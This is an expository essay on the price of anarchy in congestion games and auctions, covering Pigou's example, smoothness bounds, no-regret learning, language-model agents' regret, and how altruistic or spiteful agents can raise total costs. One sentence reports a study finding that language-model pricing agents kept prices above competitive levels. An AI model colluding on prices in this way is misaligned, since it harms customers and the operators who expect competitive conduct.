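The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, travel between two towns by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower. Self-interested drivers therefore all take the narrow road, and every trip takes an hour.

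If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. When a fraction x of drivers takes the other road, the average time is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that no network does worse than this if delays are linear and each user adds a negligible amount of traffic. A short proof starts by letting the delay on each road be ax + b, where x is the traffic and a and b are not negative. Let z be the traffic on that road in equilibrium and y the traffic in the best plan.

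1. Imagine that each driver switches to its route in the best plan while all delays stay at their equilibrium level. No driver would gain, because each already has a fastest route. The equilibrium total C is therefore at most the sum of (az + b)y over all roads.
2. Since (y − z/2)² cannot be negative, yz ≤ y² + z²/4. It follows that (az + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + ¼(az + b)z on every road.
3. Adding up the roads gives C ≤ C* + C/4, where C* is the total in the best plan. Hence C ≤ (4/3)C*.

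The proof doesn't depend on the size or shape of the network. According to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), Roughgarden and Tardos saw the result as good news because it shows that the damage self-interest can do is limited.

The 4/3 bound depends on the delays being linear. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, all drivers would still use it and need an hour, but the best plan would average about 0.28 hours, for a ratio of about 3.5. Waiting times at a server also tend to rise steeply near capacity, so an analyst should check the delay curve before applying 4/3 to agents that share a server.

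### A finite number of agents

AI agents on a platform may be few enough for each one to add noticeably to the congestion. With linear delays, the worst ratio is then 5/2, which two teams, Awerbuch and colleagues and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, proved independently. Three agents are enough to reach it. Suppose each agent has to consult several databases one after another, and the wait at each database equals the number of agents using it. Each agent has two plans that would give it the information it needs:

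| | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | R1, B1 | R2, R3, B2 |
| Agent 2 | R2, B2 | R1, R3, B3 |
| Agent 3 | R3, B3 | R1, R2, B1 |

If all three follow the short plan, each database has one user, each agent waits 2, and the total is 6. If all three follow the long plan, each R database has two users and each B database has one, so each agent waits 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. No agent gains by switching from the long plan alone. If agent 1 switched, it would share R1 with two other agents and B1 with one, and would still wait 3 + 2 = 5. The long plans are therefore an equilibrium, and their total is 15/6 = 5/2 times the total for the short plans.

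The ratio can exceed 4/3 because an agent that switches plans adds to the congestion it meets. If agent 1's arrival added no congestion, its short plan would cost 2 + 1 = 3, and it would switch. The short plans are also an equilibrium in this game, so self-interested agents might reach the lowest possible total cost. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with that total.

### The smoothness argument

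Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many proofs of such bounds have the same structure, which he called a smoothness argument. Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost in outcome s, and C(s) the total. Take any outcome s and any alternative s*, such as the best plan. For each agent, work out what it would pay if it alone switched to its part of s*, and add up these hypothetical costs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes,

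Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

Small values of λ and μ mean that the agents can do only limited harm to any one agent that switches. Now suppose that s is a Nash equilibrium. No agent gains by switching alone, so the total C(s) is at most the sum of the hypothetical costs. Combining the two inequalities gives

C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s),

and therefore, if μ is below 1, C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)]C(s*).

For congestion with linear delays, the values are λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. Consider one database with delay ax + b, which z agents use in s and y agents use in s*. An agent that switches to it meets at most z + 1 users, including itself. The y agents that use it in s* therefore contribute at most [a(z + 1) + b]y to the sum of hypothetical costs. The proof then needs one fact about whole numbers that are not negative:

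y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

At y = 0, the inequality holds because the left side is zero. At y = 1, it holds because the right side exceeds the left by (z − 1)(z − 2)/3, which is never negative when z is a whole number. For y of 2 or more, the right side is strictly larger. Multiplying by a and adding the constant part of the delay shows that the hypothetical costs at this database are at most 5/3 of its cost in s* plus 1/3 of its cost in s. Summing over all databases gives the same inequality for the totals, so the bound is (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

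In the example with three agents, every database has y = 1 and z equal to 1 or 2, the two cases in which the inequality is an equality. The hypothetical costs total 15, which equals (5/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 15. The earlier proof for tiny users has the same form, but with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, because a tiny user who switches meets traffic of z rather than z + 1.

When agents have payoffs instead of costs, a similar argument shows that their total payoff is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the highest possible total. Roughgarden applies it to a class of games that includes firms choosing where to build facilities. In this class, λ and μ are both 1, so the total is at least half of the highest possible.

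Some games have no smoothness bound. In many models where agents build a network by choosing links, every agent's cost is infinite if the network becomes disconnected. One agent switching alone to its links in the best plan could disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Other proofs still limit the cost of Nash equilibria in these models.

### Agents that learn without regret

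Learning agents may keep changing their behaviour and never reach an equilibrium, so a bound that holds only at equilibrium may not apply to them. The smoothness argument gives a bound that requires only that each agent has low regret.

Over T rounds, an agent's average regret compared with the best single action in hindsight is

rᵢ = (1/T) [Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − minₐ Σₜ Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ)],

where sᵗ is the outcome in round t. An agent learns without regret if rᵢ falls to zero, or below, as T grows.

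In any single round, an agent might have paid less by playing its part of the best plan. But that part is one fixed action, so over many rounds the average saving cannot exceed the agent's average regret. The agents' average total is therefore at most their average hypothetical costs plus the sum of their regrets. Applying smoothness as before gives

average total cost ≤ [λC(s*) + Σᵢ rᵢ]/(1 − μ).

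With linear congestion, the average total is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total plus 1.5 times the sum of the agents' average regrets. As the regrets approach zero, the guarantee approaches 2.5 times the lowest possible total, the same as for equilibrium. Roughgarden proves that smoothness always gives the best possible worst-case bound in congestion games, so allowing for agents that never reach an equilibrium does not weaken the designer's guarantee.

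One of his examples has four agents and six servers, where the wait at a server is again the number of agents using it. The agents cycle through outcomes that use either the three even-numbered servers or the three odd-numbered ones, with two agents sharing one of the three. No round is an equilibrium, because either agent at the shared server could wait less by moving to an empty one. Yet each agent waits 1.5 on average and would also have waited 1.5 at any fixed server, so its regret is zero. The total wait is 6 per round, compared with 4 if each agent had its own server. That is worse than any equilibrium without randomising, but well within the bound.

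Simple algorithms achieve low regret. Multiplicative weights, for example, gives each action a weight and lowers the weights of actions that lead to high losses. According to *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025), its total regret over T rounds with n actions grows no faster than √(T log n), even if an adversary chooses the losses. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound on average regret. If all agents use a variant that gives extra weight to the latest round, average regret shrinks much faster.

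This is the strongest argument for the self-interest baseline in systems of learning agents, because the designer doesn't need to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach or know which algorithms they use. An operator can also check the agents' regret from its logs if it can reconstruct how well other actions would have done.

The guarantee has two limits even when agents are self-interested. First, it covers the long-run average, so early rounds can be far worse. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, propose a "price of learning", which compares the cost at each moment of learning with the optimum. Second, the guarantee covers the total cost, not how that cost is divided among agents. In their simulations of transport networks, commuters who learned faster gained most from new routes, even when total efficiency improved.

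The bound also does not cover patient agents that have high regret while serving their own interest. Such an agent might accept a slow route because the others would punish it for switching, or cooperate with an opponent that plays tit-for-tat.

### Whether AI agents have low regret

The evidence on language models is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested them on sequences of decisions and on repeated games, and showed them after each round the loss that every action would have produced. Average regret shrank in many settings, but not all. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) cites Park and colleagues (2025) as finding that average regret does not shrink in some settings where losses follow no fixed random pattern. It also discusses training models to minimise regret directly.

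Regret can also depend on how the operator describes past rounds to the agents. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds and tested eight ways of describing the history. In a network with two identical roads, a 9–9 split is an equilibrium and costs each agent 300. On average, about 40% of the agents took the emptier road when they saw a summary, but only about 15% did when they saw the full transcript. The full-transcript result is roughly a 3–15 split, which costs agents 340 on average. This is worse than any equilibrium, including the one in which every agent picks a road at random (305).

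Goodyear and colleagues then added a link that created a third route. This route is never worse for the agent that takes it, but if all 18 agents take it, each has a cost of 360, compared with about 298 under the best plan. Between 4.74 and 17.71 agents took it on average, depending on the description. Agents with full transcripts generally had lower costs in this network because fewer of them took the third route. Failing to reach equilibrium thus raised the total cost in the original network but lowered it in the expanded one. Neither result tests the 5/2 bound, because no possible outcome in these networks has a total cost above about 1.3 times the optimum.

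A weaker guarantee still holds when agents have moderate regret. If each agent's average cost exceeds that of its best fixed action by at most a fraction ε, the bound for linear congestion becomes 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 2.9 for ε = 0.1 and 5 for ε = 0.5. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so an operator would have to measure ε for its own agents.

Simpler learning programs can do better than equilibrium for a while. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) studied agents in a similar network, where everyone's travel time is 2 in equilibrium and 1.5 in the best plan. With some learning rates, the agents kept jumping towards the best plan and sliding back, so their average travel time was below 2. But a designer could gain by changing its own agent's learning rate, and once every designer did so, most or all of the improvement disappeared.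 The equilibrium figure was therefore more accurate when designers competed than when all agents had identical settings.

### Bounds for a market of AI agents

Little published work applies these bounds to AI agents directly. The clearest case is *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), which studies a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder wins, pays its bid and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its costs. A self-interested agent bids less than this value to make a profit, so the best agent may bid too low and lose to a worse one.

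The price of anarchy here is the share of the best possible value that the market achieves, so higher is better. A known result guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, in any equilibrium where no agent bids above its value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that competition raises this guarantee to (1 − 1/e) + f/e if at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction f or more of the expected highest value. For f = 0.5, the guarantee is about 82%. A strong rival keeps the winning bid high, so an agent that values the prompt very little would have to bid above its value to win.

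They tested the theory on scored answers from 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. Their more general bound, which allows competition to fail on some prompts, guaranteed 79.9% for this market. The simulated market achieved 99.2% in a typical equilibrium and 98.8% in one they selected to be bad. Losses were larger where competition was weak. When one strong generalist faced three weaker, specialised models, the loss was 5.1%. Replacing one of the specialised models with a second generalist cut it to 0.8%.

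In these simulations, a solver calculated the bids and the language models supplied only the answers. The results therefore show how efficient the market would be if agents bid in their own interest, but not whether language models would bid that way.

### What the bound assumes

All these guarantees assume that the analyst has the payoffs right, that each agent minimises its own cost, that agents do not act in groups, and that the agents' total cost is what matters. Each assumption could fail for a fleet of AI agents.

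The payoffs are wrong if an agent's reward doesn't match what the designer wants to minimize. Suppose a company rewards its agents for using cheap servers but leaves waiting time out of the reward. The agents will crowd onto the cheapest server however slow it becomes. Even if they have no regret about the price they pay, the bound then applies only to price and doesn't limit the delay.

An agent may also pursue something other than its own interest. In the database example, suppose a developer instructs all three agents to be thorough, and each consults all six databases. Every database then has three users, each agent waits 18, and the total is 54, nine times the minimum. No agent minimising its own waiting time would do this. Altruistic agents can also push the total above the bound for self-interested agents, and so can malicious agents in some games.

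Agents that share an operator may act as a group. A company with 50 agents on a network could have them minimise their combined delay, and Chen and colleagues cite a result that such groups can make total delay across the network higher at equilibrium than if each agent acted alone. Agents with separate operators may not act independently either. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language-model pricing agents can keep prices above the competitive level in some deployments, and that they adapt in ways not covered by the learning rules researchers have analysed.

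Finally, the total leaves out everyone who isn't an agent in the game. Replace Pigou's narrow road with a fast server that human customers also use, and suppose that the customers' total delay is 2 when all the agents' traffic goes there and 1 when half of it does. The agents' own ratio is still 4/3. Counting the customers, total delay is 1 + 2 = 3 at equilibrium but would be 1 if all agents stayed off the fast server, so the ratio is 3. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where a crash in a market of AI agents could spread to the human economy if the two are closely connected.

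The auction model has this gap too. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users neither gain nor lose. The model also leaves out side income such as advertising. Suppose one agent's answer is worth 10 to the user, and another's is worth 6 but contains an advertisement that earns the agent an extra 5. The second agent can bid up to 11 and win. The combined value to the bidders and the platform rises from 10 to 11, but the user gets the worse answer.

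## When altruistic agents make the total worse

Agents that care about other agents' delays reduce the total delay on many networks. But altruism can also increase it, so a bound on the total delay for selfish agents may not hold for altruistic ones. Sometimes selfish agents take up the room that altruists leave for them, and sometimes altruists stay in a bad arrangement that selfish agents would have left.

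### Making room for selfish agents

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies networks with very many agents, each adding a negligible amount of traffic. Some are selfish and minimise their own delay. The others are fully altruistic (α = 1) and minimise their own delay plus the delay they cause others. If a share x of the agents uses a server with delay d(x), added traffic increases each one's delay at the rate d′(x). An altruist therefore judges that server by d(x) + x·d′(x).

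One of Brown's worst cases has three links, which could be three servers. Half the agents are altruistic and cannot access the third server.

| Server | Delay in seconds | Cost as an altruist counts it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | Everyone |
| B | 2x | 4x | Everyone |
| C | 1 | 1 | Selfish agents only |

Suppose first that all agents are selfish, but half of them still cannot use C. That half uses B, the other half uses C, and everyone waits 1 second, which is the lowest possible average. Now let the agents without access to C become altruistic. An altruist on B waits 1 second but counts 4 × 1/2 = 2 seconds, because it also slows down everyone else there. It would count 2 seconds on A as well, so it is willing to move. As altruists leave B, selfish agents move in from C, and B stays as crowded as before. In equilibrium, the altruists wait 2 seconds on A, the selfish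 agents wait 1 second on B, and C is empty. The average delay has risen from 1 second to 1.5.

Each altruist's calculation is correct if nobody reacts to its move. The agents remaining on B would then save as much time in total as the altruist loses. But a selfish agent takes its place on B, so the others save nothing and the altruist still waits a second longer.

The agents in this example are indifferent between two servers, so the original arrangement is still an equilibrium. The harm doesn't depend on this tie. If C takes 1.1 seconds instead of 1, the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. The average time is then 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 when all agents are selfish.

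In the same example, an operator could make its agents altruistic a few at a time, starting with those that cannot use C. With C back at 1 second, the average delay in the worst equilibrium is 1.2 seconds when 20% of the agents have changed and 1.5 seconds when half have. It then falls back to 1 second by the time all have changed. An operator who judged the policy by a small trial could therefore reject it even though full adoption would do no harm.

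### The perversity index

The perversity index measures this kind of harm. It divides the total cost with a mixed population by the total cost if everyone were selfish, and takes the highest value across a class of networks. An index of 1 means altruists never raise the total. The price of anarchy instead divides by the lowest possible total. Brown and Marden introduced the perversity index in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) to study road tolls.

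Brown calculates the index for series-parallel networks, which consist of single links joined end to end or side by side, then joined again in the same two ways as often as needed. If delays are polynomials of degree p and a share r of the agents is selfish, the index is

1 + p × min(r, 1 − r).

The index peaks at 1 + p/2 when the population is evenly split, and falls to 1 as the population becomes entirely selfish or entirely altruistic. The table compares this peak with the price of anarchy for selfish agents. The last column gives the range of r for which the index exceeds that price of anarchy.

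| Degree of the delay curve | All selfish, relative to the lowest possible total | Evenly split, relative to all selfish | Selfish shares for which the second ratio is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1.33 | 1.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 | 31% to 69% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 | 29% to 71% |
| 10 | 3.51 | 6 | 25% to 75% |

The two ratios have different denominators, but they can still be compared because the all-selfish total is never below the lowest possible total. If a mixed population's total is 1.5 times the all-selfish total, it is at least 1.5 times the lowest possible total. A designer who relied on the selfish bound of 4/3 would therefore underestimate the worst case.

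When most agents are selfish, the formula has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose everyone waits L if all agents are selfish. After some become altruistic, there is still at least one route that takes no longer than L. With delays of degree p, an altruist scores a route at no more than p + 1 times its delay, so it scores that route at no more than (p + 1)L. It picks the route with the lowest score, so it waits at most (p + 1)L. The selfish agents wait at most L. If a share r of the agents is selfish, the average wait is at most rL + (1 − r)(p + 1)L, which equals [1 + p(1 − r)]L.

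The bound of L on the selfish agents' wait comes from *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (2017). Sekar, Zheng and colleagues prove there, for linear delays, that the combined delay of selfish users in a series-parallel network never rises when the other users become more cautious about congestion. This caution has the same effect as altruism, so any increase in the total delay falls on the altruists. If each agent acts for a customer, the altruistic agents' customers bear the increase.

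### Harm without restricted access

In the three-server example, the altruists could not use C. The total can also rise when selfish and altruistic agents have exactly the same options. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give an example that works like a job with two stages, with two units of traffic:

- Stage one runs on server P, whose delay equals its traffic, or on server Q, whose delay is always 1.
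- Stage two runs on server S, whose delay is always 1, or on server T, whose delay equals its traffic.
- No agent may combine Q with S.
- A separate server does the whole job with a delay of 3.

If all agents are selfish, half use P and S and the other half use Q and T. Everyone waits 2, for a total of 4. If half of the agents become altruistic, each altruist counts the delay at P as 2 rather than 1, so it counts P and S together as a wait of 3, the same as the separate server. When the altruists move to that server, the selfish agents switch to P and T, the two servers that slow down with traffic. The selfish agents still wait 2, but the altruists wait 3, for a total of 5. If the separate server takes 2.9 instead of 3, this is the only equilibrium, and the total is 4.9.

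The ban on combining Q with S causes the harm. Without it, the altruists would use those two servers and wait 2, and the total would stay at 4.

Brown and Marden describe a road network with the same costs and no road between the equivalents of Q and S. It extends the network behind Braess's paradox, where opening a shortcut slows every selfish driver. In their version, each road's toll equals the delay that a driver causes there. Drivers who weigh the toll fully behave like altruists, and drivers who ignore it behave like selfish agents. Brown and Marden consider rules that set each road's toll using only that road's delay curve and traffic. They prove that if some drivers barely respond to tolls, any such rule that improves the worst case across all networks must raise the total on some network.

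### When all agents are equally altruistic

If there are very many small agents and all of them are altruistic, the total is no higher than with selfish agents, because no selfish agents are left to take the room that altruists leave. Sekar and colleagues prove this for any network with linear delays, provided all agents share a regard weight α between 0 and 1. They describe their users as overestimating congestion, but the mathematics is the same, because an agent with regard weight α treats the part of the delay that depends on traffic as 1 + α times as large. The worst-case ratio of the total to the lowest possible total falls from 4/3 at α = 0 to about 1.07 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1.

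The weights don't have to be exactly equal. If they range from 0.35 to 0.5, the bound by Sekar and colleagues is 1.27, still below 4/3. But if some agents are fully selfish and others are not, the bound is above 4/3, so it no longer shows that altruism helps.

With a small number of large agents, even identical altruists can do worse than selfish agents. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis and colleagues that, in linear congestion games where each agent settles on one plan, the total in any equilibrium is at most (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the lowest possible total. This bound rises from 2.5 to 3 as α goes from 0 (selfish) to 1 (fully altruistic), and some games reach it exactly. Chen and colleagues extended the bound to agents that keep learning.

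The database example from the previous section shows why the bound rises. Each agent's short plan uses an R and a B database of its own (R1 and B1 for agent 1), and its long plan uses the other two agents' R databases and one of their B databases. In this version, which follows an example by Chen and colleagues, the wait at an R database is now 1.5 times its number of users, while the wait at a B database still equals its number of users. If all agents follow the short plan, each waits 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the total is 7.5. If all follow the long plan, each waits 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and the total is 21.

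If all three follow the long plan and agent 1 switches to the short one, it will share R1 with two others and B1 with one, and wait 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 instead of 7, so a selfish agent would switch. The short plan is better for a selfish agent whatever the others do, so selfish agents always end up at the lowest possible total of 7.5.

An altruist also considers the other two agents. If agent 1 switches, each of them waits 1.5 longer at R1 and 1.5 less at the R database that agent 1 has left. Agent 3, whose long plan includes B1, also waits 1 longer there. The others therefore lose 1 in total while agent 1 gains 0.5, so agent 1 stays if its regard weight is above 0.5. Three such agents can remain at a total of 21, which is 2.8 times the total that selfish agents would reach.

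All three agents may want the lowest total and know how to reach it, yet still be stuck because none can lower the total by switching alone. If one agent switches, the total rises from 21 to 21.5. It falls to 17 if any two switch, and to 7.5 if all three do. This cannot happen with very many small agents and linear delays, because whenever a large improvement is possible, shifting a little traffic towards it already lowers the total.

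### A worse worst case and a better best case

Altruism makes some bad arrangements stable, but it also makes good ones stable. An altruist that could save itself a little time by disrupting the best plan will leave the plan alone. Chen and colleagues therefore find that the bound on the best equilibrium improves while the bound on the worst one deteriorates:

| Regard weight of all agents | Worst equilibrium, relative to the lowest possible total | Best equilibrium, relative to the lowest possible total |
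|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 2.5 | At most 2 |
| 0.5 | At most 2.8 | At most 1.33 |
| 1 | At most 3 | 1 |

The figure of 2 for selfish agents is not tight. Bilò gives the exact value as 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.58.

Neither column shows what usually happens, which depends on where the agents start and how they adjust. Suppose the three agents in the database example are fully altruistic and start with random plans, and then one agent at a time, chosen at random, reconsiders its plan. They reach the total of 7.5 three times out of four and otherwise get stuck at 21. The average is about 10.9, so altruism makes the average outcome worse here too, but by far less than the worst case suggests. This game is also unusual because it was designed to reach the bound.

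Altruism may usually help on more realistic networks. Sekar and colleagues simulated city traffic in which some drivers were looking for parking and others were passing through. When the parking drivers gave extra weight to congestion, the total cost fell, even if the two groups weighted it differently. The simulation covered only city driving, with delays that rise linearly with traffic, and networks of AI agents may have more barred routes than a city.

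A designer who needs a guarantee should use the worst-case figure, while one choosing between two training methods for ordinary use may care more about the typical outcome. If the worst-case bound is higher for altruistic agents, the bound for selfish agents no longer works as a guarantee for a system that includes altruistic ones, but that is not by itself a reason to train agents to be selfish.

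Operators also need to check the bound for learning agents differently when the agents are altruistic rather than selfish. The bound holds if each agent has low regret with respect to the cost it is minimising, which for an altruist includes the others' delays. An altruist that accepts a slow route will appear to have high regret if the operator measures only its own delay.

Learning agents may also fail to settle. Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that altruists can change whether there is an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and whether agents reach one by taking turns to improve their choices. With linear delays, such an equilibrium always exists if each agent gives all the others the same weight, but it may not exist when delays are nonlinear.

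### Unequal and very high regard

The bound of 3 assumes that all agents have the same regard weight, which is at most 1. If weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, a more general bound by Chen and colleagues gives about 3.2. If they range from 0 to 1, it gives 7. Bilò proves a tighter limit of 17/3, or about 5.7, for agents that each settle on one plan. This limit applies whenever no agent cares more about another than about itself, including when agents care about only some of the others.

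Agents that put more weight on others than on themselves can do much worse. For this case, Bilò reports a formula by Caragiannis and colleagues that bounds the ratio of the total at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total. On the scale used here the bound is 2 + α, so at α = 4 the worst equilibrium can have six times the lowest possible total. The bound rises without limit as α grows, because an agent stays on a very slow route to spare the others a small delay.

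### Sharing the cost of a service

Chen and colleagues show that altruism can do even more damage in cost-sharing games than in congestion games. In a cost-sharing game, each agent pays less as more agents use the same resource, whereas congestion makes a resource worse. With n agents and a common regard weight α, the worst total cost is n/(1 − α) times the lowest possible total, compared with n times for selfish agents.

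Suppose four agents can subscribe to either of two equally good data services. One costs 1 and the other costs 8, and each service's subscribers split its price equally. If all four use the expensive service, each pays 2. A selfish agent would switch to the cheap one and pay 1, but the other three would then pay 8 between them instead of 6. At α = 0.5, the agent counts that extra 2 as a cost of 1, which cancels its own saving. The agents can therefore keep paying a total of 8 when the cheap service would cost them 1, whereas selfish agents would all end up on the cheap service.

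Fully altruistic agents could all stay with the expensive service, whatever its price. An agent that switched alone would add the price of the cheap service to the total without removing the price of the expensive one, so none would switch. In the best equilibrium, however, they would all use the cheap service. For four agents, the bound on the best equilibrium falls from about 2.08 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1.

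### Where altruism is safe

Altruism helps most reliably on parallel networks, where each route is a separate link open to everyone. Brown cites earlier work showing that altruists never raise the total on these networks, even in a mixed population of very many small agents. On Pigou's two roads, making half of the drivers altruistic is enough to reach the best plan, because those drivers take the wide road. In the three-server example, giving the altruists access to C would remove the harm, because they would choose C and wait 1 second instead of 2.

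Sekar and colleagues extend the safe class to networks in which every route has at least one link that no other route uses, and to two such networks joined end to end. Their result requires that delays are linear, every agent has the same routes, and all altruists share one regard weight between 0 and 1. The rest of the population may be selfish.

Hill and Brown claim a theorem for a wider class, all series-parallel networks on which every agent may use every route and no combination of links is barred. If some selfish agents on such a network become fully altruistic, the total should never rise, even if delays grow faster than linearly.

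The claim that self-interested agents are the worst case seems slightly too broad. Suppose agents in a network can take a direct link with a delay of 8 + 2.8x, where x is the traffic on that link, or a route with two stages. The first stage offers link a (always 51.5) or link b (10x), and the second offers link c (8 + 10x) or link d (4x), in any combination. With 12.7 units of selfish traffic, everyone waits about 36.18, for a total delay of about 459.47. If 0.1 units become altruistic, they take links a and c and wait 61.5. The selfish agents send 10 units along the direct link and 2.6 through link b, and wait 36. The total delay rises to 12.6 × 36 + 0.1 × 61.5 = 459.75.

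The increase is less than 0.1%. Brown's perversity index still applies to this network and bounds the harm from so few altruists at about 0.8%. Hill and Brown's conditions are therefore useful for spotting the restrictions that make altruism dangerous, but a designer who needs a strict guarantee should use the narrower class or calculate the equilibrium.

With a small number of large agents, altruism is most clearly safe when each agent picks a single resource from the same list, such as one server for its job. If delays are linear and all agents share a regard weight α, Chen and colleagues bound the worst ratio at 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism increases. Mixed populations also benefit, with a worst ratio of at most 1.2 when half the agents are fully altruistic and half are selfish.

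These improvements depend on three conditions:

- All agents must have the same list. According to Bilò, if the lists differ, the worst case is as bad as in other linear congestion games.
- The agents must settle on a choice. If ten agents pick among ten identical servers at random, their expected total wait is 19 instead of 10. This is an equilibrium at every regard weight from 0 to 1, so altruism does not help them out of it.
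- The agents must not care too much about each other. On the formula that Bilò reports, the worst case is again above 4/3 once α exceeds about 2.3.

In other games, altruism doesn't change the bound. For one such class, which includes games where firms choose where to build facilities, Chen and colleagues prove that the total payoff is at least half of the highest possible for any mix of regard weights from 0 to 1, the same guarantee as for selfish agents. This bound applies to the class as a whole, so altruism could still lower the total in a particular game, but not below half of the highest possible.

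### A checklist for designers

A designer can use the following questions to find out which of these cases applies. The questions cover only the total, and an altruist's customer can lose even when the total improves.

1. **Can a single agent noticeably slow down a resource?** If not, continue with question 2. If so, go to question 5.
2. **Do all agents have the same regard weight, between 0 and 1?** With linear delays, altruism is then safe on any network.
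3. **If the weights differ, does every agent have the same routes, and does each route have a link of its own?** If so, a mix of selfish agents and equally altruistic ones is safe with linear delays. Licences, regional limits and data-access rules can all break the first condition, so the designer should check what each agent may actually use.
4. **If not, is the network series-parallel?** For a mix of selfish and fully altruistic agents, the total is then at most 1 + p × min(r, 1 − r) times the all-selfish total. On other networks, the designer has to calculate the equilibrium for the expected mix.
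5. **If agents are large, does each one settle on a single resource from the same list?** With linear delays, altruism up to a weight of 1 lowers the worst-case bound.
6. **If not, which arrangements would no agent leave alone?** The designer should list them for the regard weights it expects and compare their totals with the selfish ones. If altruists could get stuck, it should test whether they would escape when two or more can agree to switch together.

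## When agents gain from harming others

Spiteful agents are a problem for the self-interest baseline because they will accept a loss to harm others. But self-interest alone does not rule out harm that leaves the agent causing it no worse off. Suppose two agents submit sealed bids in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item is worth 10 to one agent and 6 to the other. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the first agent wins, pays 6 and has a surplus of 4. If the second agent bids 9.9 instead, the first still wins but its surplus falls to 0.1, while the second agent's surplus is 0 in both cases.

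A self-interested loser that knows the winner's value is therefore indifferent between bidding 6 and bidding 9.9, and either bid can be part of a Nash equilibrium. An analyst who assumes truthful bids will predict that the winner gains 4, while one who considers the worst equilibrium cannot guarantee it any gain. If the loser's regard weight is even slightly below 0, it prefers to bid 9.9.

Only the winning bidder is worse off. The seller receives 3.9 more, and the total for all three parties stays at 10, so the baseline fails for the winning bidder but not for the seller or the group.

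Bidding high costs the low-value bidder nothing only while it is sure that its rival will bid more. If the rival retaliates by bidding 9, the rival gives up a surplus of 0.1, and the low-value bidder has to buy the item for 9 and loses 3. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, by Nishimura and colleagues, models bidders who know each other's values. It predicts that spiteful bidders with low values will overbid and that bidders with high values will retaliate by underbidding. The paper's experiment with human bidders broadly agreed with the model.

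### Spiteful bidding when values are private

Bidders usually don't know each other's values, so a spiteful bidder must weigh the chance of raising its rival's price against the risk of winning at a loss. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham) calculates the equilibrium for agents that maximise a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. Equal weights correspond to α = −1 on the scale used here.

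Take two agents whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and write s for −α, the strength of their spite. In equilibrium, an agent with value v bids

- [(1 + s)v + 10s]/(1 + 2s) in a second-price auction
- [(1 + s)/(2 + s)]v in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid.

The agent with the higher value wins in both cases, so spite only moves money from the bidders to the seller:

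| Regard weight of both agents | Seller's average revenue, second-price | Seller's average revenue, first-price | Bidders' combined profit, second-price | Bidders' combined profit, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| −0.1 | 3.89 | 3.49 | 2.78 | 3.17 |
| −1 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 1.11 | 2.22 |

With self-interested bidders, first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same amount on average. Brandt and colleagues find that the second-price auction earns more if bidders have even the slightest interest in reducing others' profit, and that the two are equal again only if bidders stop caring about their own. When bidders weigh a loss to others one-tenth as heavily as a gain of their own (α = −0.1), they lose about 17% of their profit in the second-price auction and 5% in the first-price auction. A designer who assumed self-interest would expect bidders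 to do equally well in both.

An agent can even be worse off winning than losing. At α = −0.1, an agent that values the item at 5.9 bids about 6.24. A rival that values it at 6 bids about 6.33, wins, and pays about 0.24 more than the item is worth to it.

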